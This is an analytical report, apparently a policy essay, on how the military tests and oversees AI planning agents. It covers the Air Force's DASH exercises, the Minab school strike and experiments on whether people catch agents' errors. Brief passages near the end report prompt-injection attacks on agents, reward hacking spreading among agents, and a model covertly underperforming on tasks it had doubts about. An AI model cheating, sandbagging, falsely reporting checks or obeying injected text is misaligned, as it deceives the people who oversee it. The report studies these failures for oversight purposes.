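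This is probably the strongest evidence a command can get, but it covers only what someone can write as a rule. "Follow the commander's intent" is too vague for a checker. A rule against striking protected sites would not have protected the clinic, because the database listed it as a command post. The checker also has to cover every route to the action. Wang and colleagues report that one such safeguard, which protects a single agent, no longer guarantees safety when one agent uses another as a tool.

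**Measured variation.** Testers can run the same task many times with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and record how much the results differ. Rabanser and colleagues score each task by *(2p − 1)²*, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The score measures only consistency, so testers need to report the success rate beside it.

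Whether an agent's failures are predictable affects how a command can use it. Two agents may each succeed on 80% of tasks. If one always fails at the same fifth of them, the staff can learn to do those themselves, but if the other fails at random, they have to check everything. In Wan and colleagues' tests, each model passed between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once in five attempts. The share that a model passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The first figure may matter more to a planner who can throw away bad drafts, while the second matters more for an agent that sends orders.

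Measured variation also gives testers a baseline for spotting drift. If an unchanged agent's success rate moves between 94% and 99% from one batch to the next, a fall from 98% to 96% is little evidence of drift. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this sort of noise. A command could easily buy a new arrangement of agents because of an apparent improvement that is only noise.

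### Finding the cause of a change

When an agent's behaviour moves outside the normal range, testers need to know why. One method is to record everything the agent received during a run, including the model's responses and the results of its database queries, then replay it, changing one item at a time. If the planning assistant chose the wrong port, testers could replace an old weather report with the correct one and see whether the choice changes. The replay covers only what the recording captured, so it reproduces that run rather than the behaviour of the whole system in service.

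Testers could also vary only the agent's memory. They would give one copy of the assistant the memory it had built up over three months and another copy none, then set both the same problem. If only the first copy keeps recommending the same port, its memory is the likely cause. A command could also save a copy of the assistant when it passes its tests, keep that copy unchanged, and regularly give it a sample of the live assistant's problems. A growing difference between their answers would be a sign of drift, but would not by itself show that the live assistant had become worse, because the live assistant may have learned something useful.

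Teams of agents need tests of their own. Testers can plant a known fault in a message, such as a fuel figure with an extra zero, and see which agents notice it and how far it spreads. They can reword a commander's instruction slightly and check whether the sub-agents still do the same job. They can rearrange the team and run the same campaigns again. The number of combinations grows very quickly, so testers would have to choose a small set that covers each pair of important choices at least once. The team needs testing again whenever an agent is added, because that agent's good results on its own are weak evidence of how the team will perform with it.

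### AI judges

An agent can produce hundreds of steps in a run, and variation tests require many runs. Few test offices have enough experts to read every step. One option is an AI judge, a language model that reads the record of each run and marks it against written criteria. In their review, Richard and colleagues report that judges which can gather their own evidence have come close to human reliability on software tasks, but they also give several reasons not to rely on AI judges when deciding whether to field an agent.

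In the first expert-marked benchmark of such judges, none did well on every type of task. Verdicts changed when testers reworded the criteria without changing their meaning, so a score depends partly on wording. When researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions alone, the judges' false positives rose by up to 90%. An agent that explains itself well may therefore score higher than it deserves, and an enemy who can influence what it writes may be able to influence its score.

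Finding the fault is harder still. Wang and colleagues cite a test with 148 trajectories in which the best model scored only 11% at diagnosing faults. A judge may also miss the same errors as the agent, particularly if both run on the same model or receive the same false report. A judge that checked the clinic recommendation against the old database would have approved it.

Some of the evidence about agents already comes from AI judges. Wang and colleagues used Claude to analyse their 95 failed runs, and Rabanser and colleagues used a model to detect rule violations. In 37 of the 88 runs that Wang and colleagues could compare with human labels, Claude placed the origin of the fault earlier than the step that people had marked as decisive. The comparison alone is not enough to tell whether this is a real finding, which is possible because the labels answer a slightly different question, or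 just a tendency of the judge.

Simpler tools sometimes do better. Wang and colleagues used an ordinary text search to find that 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, the human labelers had blamed one of the other agents. Test offices can reasonably use AI judges to choose which of thousands of runs people should read. Before relying on a judge's verdicts, they should plant faults and count how many it finds.

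### More hopeful evidence

Rabanser and colleagues provide the broadest test of whether these problems are going away as models improve. They tested models dating from early 2024 to mid-2026. Accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of an agent's confidence estimates, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks and barely at all on open-ended research tasks, which are closer to campaign planning. Many models also did worse when someone rephrased the instructions.

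The same study found that recent models broke rules less often and that most models coped well with simulated tool failures. Recent models' stated confidence also matched their actual success rate more closely, but that alone doesn't help staff decide which answers to check. An agent that is right 90% of the time could report 90% confidence in every answer, including the wrong ones. On the research tasks, models had not become noticeably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. None of this work involved military tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues tried only one software set-up for each kind of task. Still, the experiments support the concern about repeatability that Richard and colleagues raised in their review, which had no experiments of its own.

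*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, is more optimistic about testing. It accepts that the Pentagon lacks standard safety benchmarks for open-ended uses, but argues that the department could build them for particular missions and regions, run them before each purchase, and repeat them throughout a system's life. This would be a clear improvement on relying on vendors' scores, and would work best for comparing models on a well-defined job.

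However, benchmarks also contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues discarded 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular customer-service test because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Wan and colleagues invited a reviewer to attack their finished grading software, and the reviewer found six ways to make it give the wrong mark. Outsiders found these problems because they could inspect the tests, which will be harder with secret military tests.

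Military testers are counting heavily on simulation. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon's operational test office, states that live tests cannot cover every combat scenario and that testers must keep checking simulations against physical results. The office plans to use data from early operations as well as formal tests, which fits Richard and colleagues' view that some evidence about agents will come only from service. Testers do not yet have everything they need for this work. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* asks for credible simulated ranges for autonomous systems and for more staff with skills in software and data analysis.

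In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2026) expect simulation and automated testing to become indispensable, but describe many of the current tools as prototypes. Both used to run the operational test office, so they have some reason to stress its importance. Their main example is the Joint Simulation Environment, a combat simulator for the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon underestimated the work, abandoned the original design and started again. The second version succeeded, and they consider it a gold standard. By the time it was ready, the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft, which made the faults it revealed more expensive to fix.

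A simulated headquarters would have to represent enemy deception and the habits of a tired staff, and engineers have no equations for those as they do for flight. But unlike most other test evidence about agents, the simulator would remain useful after any particular model was replaced. Testers could run each new model through the same campaigns within days of its release, as long as they kept comparing the simulator's results with those of real exercises.

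## What trials, exercises and war have shown so far

Armed forces have tried AI for planning in a handful of exercises since 2025, and the United States has used it throughout a war. The published results are mostly about speed, and few include error counts. Many concern chatbots or special-purpose planning software, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

### Planning with agents

The most favourable figure for planning agents is that they helped staffs finish mission analysis 36% faster, with work as good as or better than that of control groups. In mission analysis, an early planning step, a staff works out what its orders require and what forces, time and limits it has. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book, attributes the figure to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization".

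If this is right, an analysis that used to take ten hours would take about 6.4 hours if "36% faster" means less time, or about 7.4 if it means more work per hour. Either would be a useful gain, and both sides should want trials with control groups. But Newsroom America gives neither the organisation's name nor the number of teams. The summary mentions Thunderforge, Scale AI's prototype, but does not state outright that the teams used it. Nor does it make clear who judged the quality, or whether the judges knew which teams had agents. Until someone publishes the study, the figure is only slightly better evidence than a company's advertisement.

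Scale AI gives an uneven account of its own progress in *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026), a paper for European governments. The paper refers to agentic systems "already working in U.S. combatant commands", but later describes the newest planning agents as "under development and testing". It leaves the operational evidence to follow-on papers.

In a smaller experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College, fourteen students did a mission analysis by hand while two others used agents built on Palantir's Vantage platform, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The organisers wanted to know whether agents could match a human staff's work, and whether AI "personas" could stand in for specialists the staff lacked. They found large gains in efficiency and good written products, though people still had to oversee the results.

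Two people doing the work of 14 would be a much bigger saving than 36%. But with only one group on each side, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the agents from the ability of the two students, who may have been unusually good at this. The experiment also ended with the analysis, so it did not test whether a plan based on that analysis would have worked.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

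The Air Force has published far more numbers. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software developers watch battle managers (the crews who direct aircraft and assign weapons) and build tools for them in about two weeks. The organisers compare crews working with and without the tools. Most of the tools seem to be software that answers one kind of question rather than agents that carry out long tasks, although some may have used language models.

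The Air Force said that the first DASH, in summer 2025, made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. In the second, that August, seven teams built tools to match weapons to targets. Human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude acknowledged that not all the AI's plans were viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* described some of the options that such tools propose as nonsensical.

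The official account is more favorable. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. In one case 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, a rate at which 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid. A single adjustment would have raised the rate to more than 90%.

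Both accounts can be true, because people also make many unworkable plans. In the third DASH, in September 2025, only 48% of the human crews' options were viable and tactically valid, and the crews typically took about 19 minutes. According to *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), 97% of the best AI tool's options met the same standard, and it took under a minute. Breaking Defense reported that the problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. This is the best public evidence that AI can sometimes plan better than people as well as faster. An official who held back such a tool until it made no mistakes would be relying on crews who, by the same measure, were wrong about half the time.

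The comparison still favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against the crews' overall performance, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. The simulation also could not fully include weather, where the general said the earlier tools had made mistakes. Organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

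If errors are independent, a set of ten options at a 97% score contains at least one bad plan about 26% of the time (1 − 0.97^10), so the commander still has to look for bad plans. The set almost certainly includes a good plan, whereas three human options at 48% would all be bad about 14% of the time. The remaining danger is that the commander chooses a bad plan because it looks attractive.

Later events have added little evidence about accuracy. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in a follow-on experiment that May, but the analysis was unfinished and officials gave only initial trends. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* focuses on workload and how well Air Force and Space Force crews worked together. The Air Force now owns software that can run competing companies' tools in one test environment,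 so it could test every tool on the same problems and publish all the scores.

### Agents and Maven in the Iran campaign

In the first two weeks of this year's war with Iran, engineers at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 AI tools, with 24 hours to produce a first version of each. They used a Palantir product that coordinates and retrains agents, so this is evidence about agents in wartime, though some of the 33 may have been simpler tools. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* repeats what the command's chief data and AI officer told DefenseScoop.

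One tool summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours. Another picked out diplomatic cables on access to bases and airspace, and the command also used agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access. About half of the tools were still in use in November. The other half do not necessarily count against the method, because a command that can drop a poor tool after a few days has learned something without wasting much effort.

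Advocates of rapid deployment expect learning in use to work roughly this way. But all the figures come from one official and cover only time saved. The evidence for an Army agent is limited in the same way. Its developer's account in MeriTalk says it cut the time needed to write a spot report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Neither account includes an error rate, and if a 15-second summary leaves out cargo, the general reading it may never find out.

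American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. They reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The opening pace was more than double that of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Officials told Bloomberg that much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes in Maven, compared with hours for staffs in earlier conflicts.

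These figures show that the military can use AI to process targets very quickly, but not how many targets were correct, how many were worth striking, or how much Claude contributed. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, and much of the gain in speed may have come from putting them on one screen. In March, Lauren Kahn described Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent, so the campaign was hardly a trial of agentic AI. Counts of strikes also measure activity rather than success, because a slower staff might have hit the most important sites anyway.

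At this scale, even with a hypothetical error rate of one strike in 1,000, the campaign would have included 13 strikes on sites that the military had wrongly classified. The Pentagon has not published an actual rate.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, the United States made a mistake very similar to the one in the earlier hypothetical example of the clinic. Two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is a Bloomberg investigation that relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

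The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An American intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed the old classification into Maven with other potential targets, and the school became a recommended target for the first day.

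The officials said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) also blamed human-curated data.

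So the original error was human. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. The reporting also leaves open whether Claude had anything to do with the site being on the list. The officials describe a failure of the deployed system, in which new software passed an old record to people who thought the software had checked it. Benchmark tests of the model would not have revealed this problem.

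Other things also went wrong. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error. With so many causes, nobody can say how much AI was to blame.

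The strike is stronger evidence against rushed targeting than against AI. A slower staff using the same database could have made the same mistake, but more time and more reviewers would have given someone a better chance of checking a recent image. Misidentification also led an American drone strike to kill ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, before the military had agents built on language models.

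An agent might even have helped, because software doesn't skip the tedious work of comparing every target's record with new imagery, as people do under pressure. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. No public figures show how many anomalies they miss or how often they raise false alarms. Still, the company built these checks within months, so the military could have asked for them before the war. A trial on old cases with known answers might have revealed that Maven was not doing the checking some of its users expected.

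United Nations investigators reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude the strike was a war crime. They found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". They reached the same conclusion about a second strike that day, in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The finding concerns the duty to verify a target, which applies whatever software a military uses, so it is not evidence about how Maven performed.

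The Pentagon began its own inquiry in March, and officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon also delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By mid-October, Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the main report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in the House and Senate contained provisions to force the report's release. For now, the public account of AI's role depends on anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame software, or the people who used it, for decisions made higher up.

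### A chatbot in staff wargames

A milder case of the same over-reliance occurred in an Army War College game for staff officers in July 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that had access to Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers had discouraged its use at the start, but the team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The officers realised this half an hour into play, yet one still said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game.

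Psychologists would recognise both anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see, and automation bias, in which they trust a machine over their own judgement. The officers did find the fault, and although half an hour is not long in campaign planning, it could easily be too long in a targeting cell.

In another exercise that month, student strategists wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the chatbot's first recommendation. Neither the students nor the chatbot raised Taiwan, which the facilitator considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models, by design, cannot reason in the way a commander must in a situation without precedent. One classroom exercise with one chatbot cannot support such a broad conclusion, particularly as the scenario did not mention Taiwan and the students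 missed it too.

The paper acknowledges that its evidence is anecdotal. The evidence also concerns a chatbot running on a model that was already more than a year old, and newer agents can look up available resources before writing a plan. The finding about the officers may remain true for longer than the finding about GPT-4o, because people have more reason to trust a better model and get less practice at catching its mistakes.

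### Drone boats that collided

Simpler autonomous systems have failed more visibly. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a Navy drone boat stalled during a test off California and a second drone boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, another drone boat suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea, though he survived. The Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract for some of the software.

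These boats did not run on language-model agents, so their failures are poor evidence of how the planning assistant would reason, but better evidence of the problems of integrating different companies' software. Reuters' sources blamed a mixture of human error and software faults, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. Thunderforge and Agent Network also combine several companies' products. Their errors may be harder to notice, because a bad supply estimate can go undetected in a plan for weeks, while the collision was visible to everyone on the water.

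### Laboratory studies

Researchers can put agents in situations that no military would risk in an exercise. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

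The models played heads of state in a fictional crisis, where nobody could overrule them and no lives were at stake. A planning agent would write options for an officer, and no government has announced plans to let one command nuclear forces. The study is therefore a weak guide to how often a fielded agent would recommend escalation. Its results are more worrying when combined with those of the War College games. If an agent's first option tends to be aggressive and staff tend to anchor on the first option, the agent could push a headquarters towards escalation without making any decisions itself. The student strategists resisted that influence, but they were not facing incoming missiles.

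Models also produce false answers that sound confident. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, they made up answers up to 94% of the time. The models tested are now old, and the factual questions mainly test recall, whereas a planning agent would normally look up a ship's position. The result on nonexistent things is more relevant, because an agent that finds nothing in the database may still give a plausible answer. Testers could check for this fairly easily by asking about invented units.

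Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings. The attackers made 1.8 million attempts, some by talking to the agents directly and some by planting instructions in data. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. Even that low a success rate gives limited protection, because an attacker can keep trying. An enemy would find it harder than the contestants did, because outsiders cannot see how an agent on a classified network responds. But agents that read captured documents, intercepted messages or public news will take in text that an enemy wrote.

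Reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task, can also spread among agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those next to a cheating agent also cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

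For the planning assistant, this could mean that one sub-agent reports a fuel check it never made, and others then skip their own checks because the orchestrator accepted the report. Vaid's agents were not doing military work, and a command might use far fewer of them. But the result undermines the common hope that several agents checking one another will be safer than one. The checkers would at least need to be separate from the agents they check and unable to see how those agents got their results.

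A model may also hold back effort without being told to. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly done weaker work on some tasks it had ethical doubts about.

These studies show that ordinary models can fail in these ways, including some from companies that supply the Pentagon. They don't provide an error rate for Agent Network, because they used commercial models without military data, safeguards or trained operators, and the researchers were often looking for failures. A command that fields agents should therefore test for each of these failures. No public account of DASH or the staff college experiment describes anyone doing so.

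### What nobody has measured in public

No published trial compares how often a staff proposes wrong targets with and without an agent. DASH came closest by scoring human and machine plans on the same kinds of problem, but a plan rated "viable and tactically valid" can still target a school. The exercise supplied the facts about the target, and the scorers judged whether the proposed action would work. DASH therefore did not test for the kind of error made at Minab, where the missiles worked but the facts about the target were wrong.

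The public figures also give no basis for estimating how many threats were missed, which Central Command could count only by searching the original intelligence again. Nor can they be used to estimate the benefit to civilians that Trump claims in NSPM-11. AI may well have prevented some bad strikes in Iran by improving the intelligence picture, and a fair comparison would have to include them.

The trials were also too short to show what happens when an agent has built up months of memory or when officers have stopped writing plans by hand. A DASH lasts about two weeks, and a staff game lasts a few hours or days. The Iran campaign lasted 38 days, long enough for an agent's stored conclusions to shape later ones, but only the Pentagon has the logs that could show whether that happened.

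## Can human approval catch an agent's errors?

All sides rely on a person to approve each consequential action. The Pentagon promises this safeguard for Agent Network, and advocates of staged release would relax it only gradually. At Minab there were people between the software and the missiles, but some of them expected the software to flag stale intelligence.

### What a supervisor needs

Richard and colleagues found eight assumptions behind military testing, the last of which is that a human supervisor can spot a fault and step in. To do that, the operator needs an accurate picture of what the system is doing, what it will probably do next and where its competence ends. The operator also needs the authority to intervene, enough time to do so before harm occurs, and a manageable workload. Richard and colleagues did not assess whether these conditions can be met with agents, because that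 requires experiments on people, which their collection of testing practices did not cover.

It is hard to keep an accurate picture of an agent that changes. An officer who learned a planning assistant's weaknesses in March may be wrong about them by June, because the assistant's memory has grown. Showing the officer more of the agent's reasoning may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

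Officers nearly always have the formal authority to reject a recommendation, but using it may hurt their careers. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, the columnist Joey Gagnard asks what happens to a commander who ignores the AI and then loses. Punishing that commander would teach others to follow the software blindly. An officer who approves a bad recommendation can at least point out that it came from the software.

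Agents also increase the number of decisions and leave less time for each one. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that keeps reassigning tasks as the condition of each unit changes. The number of changes an officer has to watch then depends on the agent's output, whatever the size of the staff, and the officer has the least time when the fighting is heaviest. People who mostly monitor may also be slower to take over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that people with less automation in a simulated air traffic control task were faster to resolve conflicts that the software had missed.

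*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs, so they need to supervise the agent while it works. In the clinic example, even a careful reviewer could not have found the fault from the final recommendation alone. But watching an agent work takes far longer than reading its answer, and the staff is short of time.

### Do officers follow bad advice?

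Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, but few of their experiments used military participants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered advice, and the participant could change their answer.

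On the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in about 8% of the trials in which the AI was wrong, compared with 18% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the AI had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). This suggests that honest test results would help officers decide how far to trust an agent, and that an unfounded assurance of "rigorous testing" could do real damage.

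The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, about the same as civilians. This figure is probably misleading, because only about half of the trials included correct advice, and cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations to reach it. More likely, the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

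*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports on a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. Each participant watched a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

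These participants were not officers, and the task did not imitate real targeting procedures. But the gap between 8% and 58% may have more to do with what each group could check than with training. The cadets could compare the advice with a picture and a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown image. A commander who sees coordinates and a tidy rationale, but not the records behind them, is more like Holbrook's participants.

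The West Point experiment could not test what people do when the software fails to flag a threat, as would happen if an agent dropped a real one from its list. The cadets were also rested and judged only ten aircraft before returning to class.

### People supervising agents

The largest experiment on approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Partway through each session, one of the agent's routine permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

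Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "yes". The company's data on real users is more encouraging in one respect. These users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste rather than an error the user found. Still, a commander's staff would probably scrutinize a few whole plans more closely than a stream of small requests.

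Asking people to approve fewer actions is not enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. People who had to rule on every action approved 40% of those seven and spent about eight seconds on each decision. The figure falls to about 32% without one fairly harmless action that most people allowed, phoning the airport to confirm a flight. A second group, which saw only ten requests because a model had already allowed the rest, approved 46% of the overreach.

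A third group could set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private data. For 114 of 140 rules, they chose "ask me" when they could have chosen "never". When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that overreached. A command that wants firm limits on an agent should therefore set them before an operation rather than leave them to whoever is on duty.

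Errors that look like good work are harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to check code from an agent. Some of the code passed the basic checks but contained a hidden defect, and participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people respectively.

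People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of the difference is presumably time spent repairing the code, so slower reviewing may not have caused the better results. Seeing the agent fail visibly did not make people better overall at resolving hidden defects. They resolved about 39% of those that came before such a failure and 40% of those that came after. They resolved half of the defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. That last figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that any extra vigilance fades quickly.

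*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that much of the research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. Officers know their subject better than Yan's volunteers knew the assistant and have more reason to care, but they also get less sleep and have many more decisions to make.

### Seventeen seconds per target

Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day with them, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the system (GZERO Media, 2026). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* also reports a fivefold gain, but takes it from an anonymous official in Manson's book, so the two accounts are probably not independent. The figures describe the system's capacity rather than a headquarters' actual daily use.

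If 5,000 targets arrive at a steady rate over a day and one reviewing post, staffed around the clock without breaks, has to approve them all, the reviewer has about 17 seconds for each (86,400 seconds ÷ 5,000). That is enough time to read a summary, but not to open a recent satellite image and compare it with the file. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would take 50,000 minutes of work a day, which would need about 35 posts (50,000 ÷ 1,440), or 70 people on 12-hour shifts with no days off.

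In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to run a targeting cell with about 20 people. According to CSIS, it matched the performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff behind it. Much of the work the software took over was copying records between systems, which is tedious but gives the person doing it by hand a chance to notice that a record is ten years old.

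In practice, people review an AI's output at several points. CSIS describes analysts who confirm the labels that AI puts on objects in images, and users who compare the available aircraft or weapons and then order the strike. If three people each catch half of the errors independently, one error in eight gets past all of them (0.5³). They will catch far fewer if they all trust the same outdated database.

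A command also doesn't have to give every target the same attention. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 strikes a day, a ten-minute check before each strike would need fewer than three posts staffed around the clock. That is feasible on most days, although some targets will move in less than ten minutes. The check would not catch real threats that the agent had left out.

Staff may not keep up their scrutiny over time. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target. This is one anecdote, but it matches what happened to Anthropic's testers.

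### How to tell whether approval is real

A high approval rate can mean that the agent gives good advice or that nobody is checking. Suppose two headquarters each receive 1,000 recommendations and approve 97%. In one, the agent made 30 mistakes and the officers rejected all 30. In the other, it made 100 mistakes and the officers rejected 30 recommendations more or less at random, so they would catch about three of the mistakes and approve the other 97.

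Richard and colleagues want commands to record when operators reject a recommendation, and why. The reasons would show whether operators are finding real faults, such as an old photograph, or just disliking a plan. But if only rejections require a written explanation, busy operators have an added incentive to approve. A command could avoid this by also asking operators to explain a random sample of approvals.

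Planted errors would be more informative because the military command would know the right answers. Testers would mix false recommendations with real ones and count how many the staff reject. With 100 planted errors, they could estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. At 5,000 recommendations a day, replacing one in 500 would give them 100 planted errors in ten days. They would have to ensure that an approved fake could never reach a weapon. Anthropic handled a similar danger by changing only the text its testers saw, so approving the altered command did nothing.

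The share of errors people catch depends heavily on which errors testers plant. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people resolved between 8% and 75% of hidden defects, depending on the task. Staff who notice every target wrongly placed in the middle of the sea may still miss a school that used to be part of a base. Testers should plant the kinds of errors that have killed people, including outdated records and mismatched place names, and report the catch rate for each kind.

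Review time is the easiest of these measures to collect and also the easiest to misread. An approval after four seconds is good evidence that the officer did not open the sources, but a ten-minute delay may only mean that the officer was away from the desk. Logs of which records the officer opened would help to tell the difference. Counting clicks would not, because the programmers who resolved hidden defects spent a larger share of their time not typing, presumably reading or thinking.

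### Compared with what?

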